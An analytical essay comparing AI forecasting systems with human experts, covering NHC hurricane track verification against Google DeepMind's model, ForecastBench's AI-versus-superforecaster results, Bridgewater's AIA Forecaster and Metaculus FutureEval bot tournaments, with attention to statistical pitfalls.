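The NHC therefore issues one of the forecasts being compared and also produces the best track used to score them. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026) explain in *Forecast Verification Report*, the NHC's official review of the 2025 season, that the best track is a subjectively smoothed line. It may differ by 5 to 10 miles or more from where observers located a hurricane at a given moment. That difference matters for forecasts 12 hours ahead, when the average error is only about 20 miles, but very little for forecasts three days ahead.

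Some storms are much easier to forecast than others, so the NHC also calculates skill, which is the percentage improvement over a simple baseline:

Skill = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error

The baseline is CLIPER5, a program that extrapolates from the storm's current motion and how past storms moved, without using data on the current state of the atmosphere. In the Atlantic in 2025, its average error 48 hours ahead was 190.6 nautical miles and the official forecast's was 53.4, which gives the official forecast a skill of 72%.

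The NHC compares models only on identical sets of forecast times, the paired design described earlier, and calls this a "homogeneous" comparison. Otherwise, a model that was offline during the hardest storm would look better than it was. Google's model was not available at the start of the season, so the comparison leaves out the first two Atlantic storms and the first five in the eastern Pacific.

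The comparison also uses only "early" guidance, meaning forecasts ready by the NHC's own deadline. When a model runs too slowly for that, the NHC shifts the model's previous run to match the storm's latest position. The AI model's forecasts therefore don't draw on later data about the storm than the official forecast does.

### The 2025 results

The NHC issued 240 Atlantic forecasts in 2025. The average official error rose from 20 nautical miles at 12 hours to 162 at 120 hours, and was below the previous five-year average at every lead time. The table gives average errors from Cangialosi and colleagues for the forecasts that the NHC and the AI model both made, with the number of forecasts compared.

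| Hours ahead | Atlantic: official | Atlantic: AI | Forecasts | E. Pacific: official | E. Pacific: AI | Forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 20.4 | 19.6 | 193 | 18.0 | 18.3 | 180 |
| 24 | 31.1 | 26.4 | 170 | 27.3 | 27.5 | 157 |
| 36 | 41.9 | 34.8 | 155 | 35.2 | 34.5 | 135 |
| 48 | 49.2 | 41.4 | 135 | 41.1 | 38.7 | 116 |
| 60 | 62.2 | 50.8 | 117 | 46.7 | 42.0 | 99 |
| 72 | 81.4 | 66.5 | 103 | 52.6 | 45.3 | 87 |
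| 96 | 113.9 | 111.7 | 78 | 77.8 | 56.7 | 66 |
| 120 | 168.5 | 173.1 | 59 | 111.9 | 87.3 | 49 |

From 24 to 72 hours, the AI model's errors were 15 to 18% smaller than those of the official Atlantic forecast. Cangialosi and colleagues write that the model "slightly outperformed" the official forecast from 12 to 72 hours, which understates the difference. They may have written "slightly" because they were looking at skill, the improvement over a crude baseline, where the gap seems narrower. At 48 hours, the official forecast had a skill of 74% on these cases and the AI model 78%. Both improved on the baseline so much that a sizeable difference between their errors amounts to only four percentage points of skill.

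In the eastern Pacific, however, the AI model and the official forecast were about equally accurate up to 36 hours. Beyond that the AI model was more accurate, with errors 27% smaller at 96 hours and 22% smaller at 120. The official forecast was a strong benchmark. Its errors in the eastern Pacific were the lowest on record at every range from 24 to 120 hours, and in the Atlantic it was more accurate from 12 to 96 hours than every model in the table except Google's.

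Press coverage was bolder. In November 2025, months before the official review, Local 10's *This hurricane season two forecast models stand out* (2025) called Google's model the star of the season. The next summer, the Miami station's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) went further, reporting that AI models had beaten the official forecast "across nearly every forecast period". In the Atlantic that is literally true of Google's model, which had the smaller error at seven of the eight ranges. But two of those seven leads were only 0.8 and 2.2 nautical miles, and Google's was the only AI weather model in the official track comparison.

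The AI model had no such lead in forecasting intensity, the speed of a storm's strongest winds. In the Atlantic, the two forecasts were similarly accurate at most ranges. In the eastern Pacific, the AI model's errors were 8 to 27% larger than the official forecast's at all eight ranges.

The NHC's forecasters also did well on rapid intensification, a rise in wind speed of at least 30 knots (about 35 mph) within 24 hours. They detected more cases than the real-time models did. They also had a higher ratio of correct forecasts to all cases in which rapid intensification was forecast, happened or both, a measure that counts false alarms as heavily as misses. However, this comparison pools storms from 2023 to 2025, and the forecasters had Google's model for only part of 2025, so it mostly shows that they beat older models. It also covers only storms that did intensify rapidly, which favours anyone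 who predicts rapid intensification too often.

The 2025 results also provide a check on an earlier backtest. According to EconoTimes' *NHC Shifts Isaias Forecast East as AI Models Point Farther East* (2026), a study of storms from 2023 and 2024 gave Google's cyclone model an average five-day error of 230 km, against 370 km for the European weather centre's physics-based ensemble, a lead of 38%. In the live 2025 comparison, Google's five-day lead over the European centre's main physics-based model was 36% in the eastern Pacific but less than 1% in the Atlantic. The comparisons differ in some ways, since the backtest used an ensemble and the 2025 comparison a single run, but anyone relying on the backtest alone would have expected far too large a lead in the Atlantic.

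### Hurricane Isaias

In early October 2026, a tropical depression formed in the Gulf of Mexico. Physics-based models tended to forecast a weak, slow storm that would hit Louisiana or Mississippi, while AI models tended to forecast a stronger, faster one that would hit Alabama or the Florida panhandle. According to the National Hurricane Center's *Hurricane Isaias Tropical Cyclone Update* (2026), Isaias came ashore near Destin, in the panhandle, at about 8:30 pm Central time on Friday 9 October, with winds of 105 mph.

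The AI models' forecasts were clearly right in that disagreement. Lowry (2026), in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal*, reports a preliminary analysis by HurriLab, a company founded by the NHC's former science chief. The European and American physics-based ensembles put landfall too far west and at least 24 hours too late. Google's model put landfall closest to Destin, and three days ahead it predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours.

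But this disagreement was between two kinds of computer model. To find out whether AI also beat the experts, a reader has to check the official forecast, which was never simply the physics-based one.

The NHC issued its first advisory on the afternoon of Tuesday 6 October. By early Wednesday its forecast track put the storm near Mobile, Alabama, by Saturday, according to *Tropical Storm Isaias* (2026) on Atmostorm, an unofficial site that republishes NHC advisories. Mobile is about 80 nautical miles west of Destin but well east of Louisiana, so the official forecast began between the two groups of models.

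At 10 am on Wednesday the NHC moved its track east. EconoTimes reports that the new track still lay west of both GDMI and HCCA, a blend that weights models by their past performance and corrects their known biases. By 10 pm the NHC was giving GDMI and HCCA extra weight in its official forecast.

The National Hurricane Center's *Hurricane Isaias Discussion Number 7* (2026), issued at 4 am on Thursday, describes a split between physics-based models, whose tracks were further west, and AI models, whose tracks were further east. The forecaster kept the track close to the previous one and relied on GDMI and HCCA, which he called "our best performing track guidance this year". The forecast track ran due north along 87.6°W and crossed the Alabama coast just west of the Florida border.

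Isaias crossed the coast at 86.5°W, about 57 nautical miles further east than forecast. The forecast had the timing right to within about two hours. Interpolating between its published positions gives a total error of roughly 60 nautical miles at landfall, a little more than the NHC's 2025 average for forecasts that far ahead.

By Friday morning the storm was about 200 miles south of the western panhandle and had strengthened to Category 3, with winds above 120 mph (Lowry 2026, *Isaias a Major Hurricane, Poised to Strike the Northern Gulf Coast*). Climate Central's *Climate change supercharged the warm Gulf waters fueling Hurricane Isaias*, published as the storm approached, reported that it was forecast to make landfall between Alabama and Florida late that day.

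The AI model and the human experts therefore disagreed about the track, but the clearest evidence comes from Wednesday, and the experts soon moved their forecast most of the way towards the AI's. The storm ended up east of the official track, so the AI model was probably closer on that first day. But the NHC's director, Michael Brennan, says in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) that Google's model did worse than the official forecast at predicting how strong Isaias would be.

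### The 2026 season

The NHC published its review of 2025 on 30 March 2026, so its review of 2026 is some months away. The fullest figures so far come from James Franklin, a former NHC branch chief, who compares the forecasts during the season. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports Franklin's results up to 6 September for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific combined. Google's model had smaller track errors than the official forecast, by as much as 30% at five days. The two were about equally accurate on intensity, and HCCA was more accurate than either. Franklin's preliminary figures from mid-October, after Isaias, still showed smaller track errors for the AI model in both oceans.

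These results match the overall finding of 2025 but differ in some details. In the Atlantic in 2025, the AI model was strongest one to three days ahead and had lost its lead by day five. In 2026 its biggest advantage came at days four and five, as in the eastern Pacific the year before. This may be because the combined figures probably come mostly from Pacific storms. By 10 September the eastern Pacific had reached N in its list of storm names, while the Atlantic had no hurricane until Isaias in October. Google has also upgraded its model since 2025, so the two seasons' results are not from exactly the same system.

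### Forecasters who see the AI's answer first

The earlier sections recommended that both sides finish their forecasts before either sees the other's. Hurricane forecasts don't meet this condition, because forecasters at the National Hurricane Center (NHC) read the AI model's output before they issue their own forecast every six hours. In one 2026 discussion, the NHC placed the official track for the Pacific storm Iselle closest to HCCA, a consensus of several models, and GDMI, Google DeepMind's forecast. In another, it moved a weakening storm's track towards the equator, "closest to the Google DeepMind ensemble mean".

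A simple model shows what this does to the scores. Suppose the forecasters would have made an error *h* on their own, the AI model makes an error *a*, and the official forecast gives the AI a weight *w*:

Official error = *wa* + (1 − *w*)*h*

If the AI's forecast is 10 miles too far east, and the forecasters average it with their own, which is 50 miles too far west, the official forecast is 20 miles too far west. The published errors would then be 20 miles for the official forecast and 10 for the AI, although the forecasters would have been off by 50 without the AI. Averaging can also make the official forecast beat the AI when the forecasters alone would have done no better. If the AI is 30 miles too far east and the forecasters would have been 30 miles too far west, the average is exactly right.

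Hurricane Melissa, which struck Jamaica in October 2025 as a Category 5 storm, may be a real example of experts beating an AI model partly with its help. Reinhart, in *2025 Hurricane Season Summary & Challenges*, shows that the official intensity forecasts beat all the models up to 96 hours ahead, and that the NHC predicted a Category 5 landfall nearly three days in advance. But Norcross, in *Thinking about El Niño, Hurricane Season 2026, and AI*, writes that by then the NHC had enough confidence in Google's model to forecast a Category 5 explicitly.

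It is hard to tell how much the forecasters relied on the AI model over 2025 as a whole. If they had followed it closely, their skill should have risen where the model was strongest. In the Atlantic, the model's clearest lead was from 24 to 72 hours, and official skill there stayed within about 1.5 points of its 2020–24 average. In the eastern Pacific, the model led from 48 to 120 hours, and official skill at those ranges rose by 3.5 to 8 points. The forecasters may have relied on the AI more in the Pacific, but the difference could equally come from the storms or better conventional models.

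The scores show that, on average, the forecasters did not improve on the AI model's track in 2025. If they had copied GDMI whenever it was available, their track errors would have been smaller at most ranges in both oceans. They had little reason to do so at the time, because the model was new. The National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* describes 2025 as a season of experimentation with AI. By October 2026 the model had a record, and forecasters openly relied on it for Isaias.

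The forecasters also try to keep their track steady, which track error doesn't measure. A model's track can swing back and forth from one run to the next, and a county deciding on an evacuation can't reverse its decision every six hours. The NHC therefore moves its track gradually, and Lowry says it knowingly gives up some accuracy to do so. His example is Hurricane Lowell, which passed close to Hawaii in September 2026. Google's model had much smaller errors than the official forecast, but its early tracks jumped around far more. The NHC's gradual changes may explain some of the AI model's lead, and a county might reasonably prefer the steadier forecast. To settle which forecast is more useful, the two sides would also have to agree on a score for steadiness.

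To compare the AI model with experts working without it, the NHC could ask a forecaster to save a private track before opening the AI output, then use everything available for the public forecast. This would take a few minutes per forecast and would not put anyone at risk. Forecasters would still have to use conventional physics-based models for the private tracks, since no modern forecaster works without them, so the test would compare the AI model with experts who use those models.

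### A dozen storms

The table above includes 193 Atlantic forecasts at 12 hours and 103 at 72 hours, but they come from at most 11 storms. The Atlantic had 13 named storms in 2025, and the comparison leaves out the first two. Forecasts for the same storm are far from independent, because a model that misjudges the winds steering a storm often repeats the mistake in its next few forecasts.

The formula for correlated outcomes gives a rough estimate of how much information is lost when forecasts come from the same storm. If the 103 forecasts at 72 hours came equally from 11 storms, about nine per storm, and score differences within a storm had a correlation of 0.5 (an illustrative figure), the forecasts would carry as much information as about 20 independent ones. The true number of storms at that range is probably lower than 11, because short-lived storms produce no three-day forecasts to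 score.

A few storms can also dominate an average. Cangialosi and colleagues note that the official errors in 2025 were low for Erin, Humberto and Melissa but much larger for Imelda and Fernand. They do not break down the AI model's errors by storm, so it is unclear whether the AI was better on most storms or much better on one or two. Reinhart describes the AI model as comparable to or slightly better than the official forecast on Melissa's track, so its lead must have come mainly from other storms.

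The safest analysis would treat each storm as a single observation and count which side had the smaller average error. With 11 storms, the AI model would have to win 10 to pass the usual 5% threshold. Nine wins would not be enough, because two equally good sides would split the storms 9 to 2 or more unevenly about 6.5% of the time. If the 13 eastern Pacific storms in the comparison were added, the AI model would need to win 18 of 24. This count ignores the size of each win, so a method that used the sizes might need fewer storms.

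The best evidence so far for the AI model's lead in forecasting tracks is that it appeared in two oceans in 2025 and again in 2026, with largely different storms each time. A third season with the same result would strengthen the case, but the model may have been updated by then. In Meszaros's report, Lowry says that developers can update an AI model within months or even weeks, while physics-based models are updated once a year at best. The Atlantic averages about 14 named storms a year, so developers could replace a version before it has forecast enough storms to be judged on its own.

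## ForecastBench: AI systems against a 2024 superforecaster panel

ForecastBench, a public contest for AI forecasters, asks 500 questions every two weeks, on subjects from riots to interest rates. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the contest, announced that AI systems were probably as accurate as superforecasters. But those superforecasters had made their forecasts two years earlier, on a different set of questions.

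### From question to score

In *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a program collects new questions from nine sources every night, and a language model filters out the poor ones. There are two kinds of question. A program writes the dataset questions by filling in templates from public records, such as economic statistics or counts of political violence. An example is whether the Philippines would have more riots in a particular 30 days than its recent average. Market questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and from forecasting platforms such as Metaculus. An example is whether a human would set foot on Mars by 2030. Each market question has a "market price", which is the probability implied by the bets or the platform's combined forecast.

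Each round follows a timetable that Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, in *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench*, set out for entrants:

1. Ten days before the forecasts are due, the program draws 250 dataset questions and 250 market questions.
2. On the due date, the institute publishes the questions at midnight UTC, and AI teams have until the end of that day to upload their forecasts. With so many questions, people can't easily answer them by hand.
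3. A day later, the institute publishes the forecasts, so nobody can quietly change one.
4. After 14 days, the institute starts scoring the forecasts as answers arrive. Dataset questions ask about as many as eight dates, from one week to ten years ahead.
5. After 50 days, the system joins the main ranking. The institute found that it needs about that long to estimate accuracy reliably.

The overall score gives dataset and market questions equal weight. Since March 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute has published it as a Brier Index, which is (1 − √Brier score) × 100. A perfect forecaster scores 100, and one who always says 50% scores 50. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds called the index strictly proper in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, but a reader pointed out that taking a square root can break that property, and the institute agreed. On a single question, the index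 is the linear score described earlier, which rewards overconfidence. The error doesn't affect the ranking, because the index ranks forecasters in the same order as the Brier score.

### The 2024 panel

In July 2024, 39 superforecasters spent nine days forecasting the answers to 200 questions. Each first worked alone on 20 randomly chosen questions. About halfway through, the organisers let them read each other's forecasts, discuss them and answer more questions. Every question received at least three forecasts and about eight on average, and the median counted as the panel's answer.

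AI systems forecast the same 200 questions as the superforecasters, before the outcomes were known. The superforecasters were more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.096 against 0.122 for the best AI system, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (p < 0.001). The median forecast of 500 members of the public scored 0.121. For market questions that were still open, Karger and colleagues used the latest market price in place of the outcome.

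### Comparing forecasters who answered different questions

Newer AI systems have answered different questions, so the institute adjusts every score for difficulty. A plain average would favour forecasters who had easier questions.

For a market question, ForecastBench subtracts the market's Brier score from the forecaster's. Suppose an AI system gives 90% to an event that the market prices at 95%, and the event happens. The system's Brier score is 0.01 and the market's is 0.0025, so the system's adjusted score is +0.0075, slightly worse than the market. A superforecaster gives 65% to a different event, which the market prices at 60% and which also happens. Her Brier score is 0.1225 and the market's is 0.16, so her adjusted score is −0.0375. She ranks above the AI system even though her unadjusted score is much worse.

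Dataset questions have no market price, so a statistical model estimates the difficulty of every question and the skill of every forecaster together, using questions that several forecasters answered. If the superforecasters beat model A by 0.03 in 2024, and model B beats model A by 0.03 on later questions, the method rates model B level with the superforecasters, although the two never answered the same question. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger acknowledged in *How well can large language models predict the future?* (October 2025) that the comparison between the superforecasters and GPT-4.5, then the best AI system, was "fully extrapolated" through models in between.

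Each link in such a chain adds some error. Model B may also beat model A partly because model A's knowledge is out of date, which would make model B look better than it is in the comparison with people. To limit this, the institute stops using a model to estimate difficulty once it is more than a year past its training cutoff, according to *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an independent analysis of the benchmark's data and code.

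The adjustment for market questions has a different weakness, because it treats hard questions and badly priced ones the same way. By August 2026, 57 of the panel's market questions had resolved. The market's Brier score on them was 0.100, worse than its 0.077 across all of the benchmark's resolved market questions. If the panel's questions were harder, the adjustment correctly accounts for that. But if markets were less accurate in 2024, the superforecasters were compared with market forecasts that were easier to beat than the ones AI systems are compared with now.

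Dominus checked whether the panel had gained from an unusual mix of confident and uncertain prices, and found that correcting for this changed its score by only 0.0006. The correction does not account for how long the questions took to resolve. The panel's 57 questions had two years to resolve, while a system that entered in May 2026 had at most three months of results by August. If superforecasters or AI systems beat the market by more on questions that take longer to resolve, the comparison is off by an unknown amount.

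### The July 2026 result

The gap had been closing for some time. In October 2025, the superforecasters had an adjusted Brier score of 0.081, compared with 0.101 for GPT-4.5. In March 2026, Kučinskas and colleagues extrapolated the trend in the index and projected parity in May 2027, with a 95% range from April 2026 to May 2028. If the July finding is right, parity came near the early end of that range.

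The Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, ranked a system from the company Cassi AI first among the AI entries. Cassi's system breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and collects forecasts from several language models. Another model then produces the final forecast. The institute tested whether each leading system could be as accurate as the superforecasters. The one-sided p-value was 0.41 for Cassi's system, 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from Elon Musk's company xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one, in the same direction, about 41% of the time.

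None of these results shows a significant difference, but that doesn't establish that the AI systems and the superforecasters perform equally well, and the announcement gives no non-inferiority margin. The panel's score was also imprecise. In the 2024 results, its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.076 to 0.116, about 0.02 either side of the estimate. That is as much as the gap between the superforecasters and GPT-4.5 in October 2025. The difficulty adjustment removes some of this uncertainty, but a modest lead for either side could easily go undetected.

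The institute also reported that 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on its preliminary board. This board leaves out market questions. A system can appear on it about ten days after entering, once at least 225 dataset questions have resolved.

The institute warned that its extrapolation from 2024 grows less reliable with time, that the results could shift as more questions resolve, and that the evidence fits parity better than an AI lead.

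### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment, a company that grew out of Tetlock's forecasting project, sells superforecasters' predictions to governments and businesses. It could lose customers who came to believe that a cheap AI system was as good. The institute gains attention when its benchmark makes news, and a grant from the foundation Open Philanthropy pays for the benchmark until at least mid-2027. An AI victory would not serve all of the institute's interests, though, because Tetlock, who made superforecasters famous, co-wrote the benchmark paper. The AI companies can advertise a high rank.

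Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, published eight days after the announcement, objects mainly that AI developers can improve their systems every few weeks, while the human baseline is still the superforecasters' work from July 2024. The company adds that the superforecasters worked "largely alone" and could barely update their forecasts, although research from the Good Judgment Project found that teams do better than individuals.

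The complaint about teamwork is only partly right, since the panel members could talk to each other for roughly the second half of the nine days. But according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, even a basic commission from the company uses 16 or more superforecasters per question, about twice the panel's average, and lets them update their forecasts as news arrives. The benchmark therefore can't show that an AI system matches a superforecaster team at its best.

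A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* makes the opposite complaint, that the benchmark compares one AI system with the median of a group of people. A group's median usually beats most of its members. The objection was reasonable when the AI entries were single models, but it is weaker now that the leading teams also combine many forecasts. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, reports that xAI described averaging eight forecasts per question.

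One advantage of the frozen baseline is that the 2024 panel, unlike the hurricane forecasters, could not have consulted the AI systems it is now compared with.

Good Judgment also objects to the rankings and the questions. In March 2026, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary board, but by mid-April three of them had fallen below as more questions resolved. The company took this as a sign of noise in a small sample. The institute says its analysis shows that early rankings are robust, but the April reversal is a reason to treat the 17 entries in July with caution. Rankings change even on the main board. According to Dominus, the institute's analysis found that only about 70% of the systems in the top quarter on market questions after 50 days stayed there.

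In April the company could also cite the superforecasters' wide lead on market questions, where they had an index of 80.3 and the best AI system had 75.8. Cassi's new system, which entered on 10 May and joined the ranking on 29 June, has since overtaken them. By August it had an index of 76.6, and the superforecasters had 75.6.

The superforecasters' index fell by 4.7 points in those four months even though their forecasts had not changed. The institute adds the average difficulty of all market questions to each adjusted score before converting it to the index, and that average had risen by more than a third. An April index therefore can't be compared with an August one. On the adjusted Brier score, which does not drift this way, Cassi's system and the superforecasters beat the market by 0.022 and 0.017 respectively. The confidence intervals that Dominus gives imply that the difference of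 0.005 is less than half its standard error, so it is no evidence that either is better.

The company's remaining complaint is about relevance. AI developers know the templates for the dataset questions and can train for them. Some market questions are similar, such as whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo. Few resemble the unusual political and business problems that Good Judgment's clients bring, and all have yes-or-no answers. The questions that have resolved so far are also mostly short-term. The institute accepts the criticism of yes-or-no questions and planned to add other formats in autumn 2026.

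Good Judgment cites a *Financial Times* backtest on US interest-rate decisions since November 2024 as a better test. The AI system did about as well as the market, and Good Judgment says its superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on such decisions. But the US central bank sets rates only eight times a year, so the test can have covered only about 14 decisions.

### Many entries and one human score

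Any team can enter ForecastBench every two weeks, and some enter several systems. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a survey respondent who warned that "given enough evaluations, eventually one will fall under this mark by chance". For example, if ten systems are all slightly worse than the superforecasters, and each has an independent 10% chance of ranking above them through luck, there is a 65% chance that at least one will.

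Dominus tested for this on market questions by comparing the forecasts of 527 entries, each with at least 50 resolved market questions, with the market price. Before correcting for the number of tests, 437 entries were significantly worse than the market. If the other 90 were all exactly as good as the market, about two would still appear significantly better by chance. Two entries did, Cassi's system and the superforecasters, but neither result was significant after a standard correction for running 527 tests.

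Dominus argues that the superforecasters and Cassi's system deserve a more lenient, uncorrected test because other people had singled them out before the analysis began. This is fair for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark's reference point from the start and have an uncorrected p-value of 0.017 against the market. It is less fair for Cassi's system, whose p-value is 0.004, because the institute had singled it out for coming top in the same contest. Its August score would still include some of the luck that put it there.

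However, luck is a poor explanation for the general pattern. Cassi and xAI shared second place behind the superforecasters in January, and newer entries from both were among the leaders again in July. Teams that did well by chance in January would be unlikely to do so again. Google DeepMind's entry independently reached a similar level.

The 17 entries on the preliminary board are weaker evidence than 17 independent results would be. The top three all came from one company, Torchcast, and presumably make many of the same mistakes. All 17 are also compared with the same human score, so if the panel was unlucky with its dataset questions in 2024, every entry benefits. The human score on these questions uses 521 results, but they come from only about 110 questions, each scored at several dates. A superforecaster who misjudges a trend at 30 days will often misjudge it at 90 days too.

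### Copying the market price

For its main ranking, ForecastBench gives entrants the market price from the day it drew the questions, and a system can repeat that price as its forecast. Bastani and colleagues found in October 2025 that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices in its prompts and matched them exactly in 26 of 122 cases. Good Judgment complains that the July announcement did not mention this problem.

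Dominus calculated that in August 2026, a system that repeated the market price from its prompt would have had a market index of 70.9, and one that looked up the newer price on the due date would have had 72.3. Cassi's system had 76.6, so copying alone can't explain its position. The superforecasters had the prices too, and one of them wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right."

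Most entries would have scored better by copying the market price. Dominus found that 442 of the 527 scored significantly worse than the market, even after correction for multiple tests. Dominus describes this as losing to the price entrants were given, but the calculation uses the price on the due date, which was ten days newer and more accurate. Against the price entrants actually received, 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard (75%) did no better than copying. The first comparison is still reasonable for systems with web access, which could have looked up the newer price.

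Simple AI systems get almost all of their score on market questions from the market price. The institute runs its own basic models on the same questions with and without the price. Their typical index was 68.1 with it and 51.5 without it, which is barely better than always saying 50%.

More advanced systems depend less on the market price. Cassi's earlier version compared its forecast with the price and reconsidered if the two were far apart. This improved its Brier score by almost 0.01, a large gain given that the whole gap to the superforecasters was 0.017. Using the price is sensible if the aim is the best forecast, but a company asking about its own supplier will usually have no market to consult. Matching superforecasters on questions with a public price does not show that an AI system could match them on the company's question.

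Giving both sides the market price also makes the questions less able to show which side forecasts better. Each side starts from the same number and needs a reason to move away from it. In about half of the market questions, the price is within five percentage points of 0 or 100%, which leaves little room to disagree.

### Bridgewater's AIA Forecaster

Eight months before the institute's announcement, researchers at the investment firm Bridgewater reported parity on a different kind of test. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie et al., 2025) describes a system in which ten AI agents research a question separately. A supervising agent identifies where they disagree and runs further searches to settle those points. A formula then moves the forecast further from 50%, because language models tend to be too cautious.

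The researchers ran the system on the questions the superforecasters had answered in July 2024, and it scored 0.1076 against the panel's 0.1110. This comparison needs no adjustment for difficulty, because both sides answered the same questions. But it was a backtest, so the researchers had to keep the system from finding out what had happened since.

The researchers estimated that 1.65% of search results revealed later information. When they replaced the forecast with 50% on every question with at least five suspicious results, the Brier score of a simpler version of the system rose only from 0.1159 to 0.1166. This suggests that leaks had little effect on the score, though the language model that looked for them missed 9 of the 25 that people found in a sample of 502. The researchers also used these same questions to compare several search tools and ways of combining forecasts, so the system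 may have been tailored to them. They reduced that risk in the last step by taking the strength of the final formula from earlier research instead of fitting it.

Alur and colleagues also ran a prospective test on markets that were open in mid-August 2025, 64 of which had closed by 26 August. The AI system, which had no access to market prices, scored 0.1002, and the market price scored 0.1111. The researchers acknowledge that 64 markets are too few to tell which was more accurate. In the earlier example of 60% against 50%, detecting a lead of 0.01 took about 750 questions. The system's lead may well have been luck, because in a much larger backtest on 322 actively traded markets it did worse than the price, at 0.126 against 0.111. The prospective test also included no superforecasters.

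| Test | Forecasts before outcomes? | Opponent | Same questions? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench, 2024 | Yes | Superforecasters | Yes | Superforecasters clearly ahead |
| AIA backtest, 2025 | No | Superforecasters | Yes | No significant difference |
| AIA live markets, 2025 | Yes | Market price | Yes | No significant difference |
| ForecastBench, July 2026 | Yes | Superforecasters | No | No significant difference |

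The 2024 test is the only one in which AI systems and superforecasters answered the same questions before the outcomes were known, and its AI systems are now long out of date.

### A new panel

The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, which could fill that gap, but it had apparently published no results by early December. Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* on 19 November that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people. He had recently talked to people at the institute, but the ForecastBench evidence he cited was still the July announcement. Live contests elsewhere also suggest that AI and human forecasters are close in skill. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that professional forecasters finished ahead of a team of bots that summer, but the margin was far from statistically significant.

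Good Judgment expects that another one-off round would bring the human forecasts up to date without fixing the design. It would prefer a continuing contest in which both sides update their forecasts and decision-makers choose the questions. Superforecasters on a new panel could also ask a strong AI system for its view before giving their own, a problem the 2024 panel largely avoided. As with the hurricane forecasts, saving a private forecast before consulting the AI system would solve this, and a second forecast afterwards would show whether people still add anything to the system's answer.

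## Metaculus: bots and professional forecasters on the same live questions

ForecastBench compares new AI systems with forecasts that people made in 2024. The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids that problem in its FutureEval tournaments, where professional forecasters and AI bots answer the same questions in the same weeks. Each bot is a program that researches a question, uses one or more language models to make a forecast, and submits it. The professionals have beaten the bots in all six seasons that compared them, but in both 2026 seasons their lead was small enough that it could have been luck.

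### How a season works

Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* covers the season from 7 January to 15 April 2026. Companies, hobbyists and Metaculus itself entered 173 bots, which forecast on 297 scored questions. One question asked how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter, and another asked whether OpenAI would file to go public before 15 March.

Each week, Metaculus randomly picked some of the upcoming bot questions, with a few scheduling constraints, and also gave them to ten professionals chosen for their forecasting records on the platform. The professionals answered 100 questions, one of which proved too ambiguous to resolve.

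The professionals had three days for each question, and the bots had the last hour and a half of those three days. Neither side could see the other's forecasts, but the professionals could see each other's and discuss them in a comment section. Metaculus scored the forecasts that stood when the question closed, so professionals who answered on the first day and never updated their forecast relied on slightly older news than the bots.

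The professionals may also have used AI. De Neufville (2026) writes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that top human forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their analysis. He works with Preseen, a company that makes AI forecasters.

Metaculus chooses the bot team by ranking the bots on the questions that the professionals did not answer and taking the top ten. This keeps a bot from making the team through luck on the questions used for the comparison. In spring, two bots, cassi and jonahSingerbot, were in the top ten across all 297 questions but missed the team because they ranked lower on the bot-only questions. Both had been among the best bots on the professionals' questions, so including them would have inflated the team's score.

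The bots still have one advantage, because Metaculus picks them on results from the season under way and the professionals on their past records. A company that wanted forecasts in January could not have known then which ten bots to ask.

Metaculus then combines each team's forecasts into one. For yes-or-no questions, it takes the median. For multiple-choice questions, it takes the median for each option and rescales the results to add up to 100%. For numeric questions, each forecaster gives a probability curve, and Metaculus averages the curves.

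### The head-to-head score

If the bot team gave the actual outcome a probability *b* and the professionals gave it *p*, the difference between their log scores is ln *b* − ln *p*. Metaculus multiplies this by 100:

Head-to-head score = 100 × ln(*b*/*p*)

Suppose the bots give an event 50% and the professionals give it 60%. If it happens, the bots score 100 × ln(0.5/0.6), or about −18. If it doesn't, they score 100 × ln(0.5/0.4), or about +22. A score of zero means both teams gave the outcome the same probability. On numeric questions, the score compares the two teams' probability densities at the true value.

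In the second quarter of 2025, the bot team averaged −20.03. Since e^(−0.2003) is about 0.82, the bots typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 18% lower than the professionals did, such as 49% where the professionals gave 60%.

Dividing the total score by 100 gives the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. If the questions were independent, the outcomes of the 93 questions that season were more than 100 million times as likely under the professionals' forecasts as under the bots'. For the 99 questions in spring 2026, the ratio was only about 3.4.

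### Six seasons of results

The scores below come from Metaculus' spring analysis and Wilson's summer report. The summer interval is calculated from the reported score and p-value. The last column converts each average score into the probability the bots would have given an outcome that the professionals put at 60%.

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval | Bots' equivalent of 60% |
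|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 54% |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | 55% |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 50% |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 | 49% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | 59% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 | 60% |

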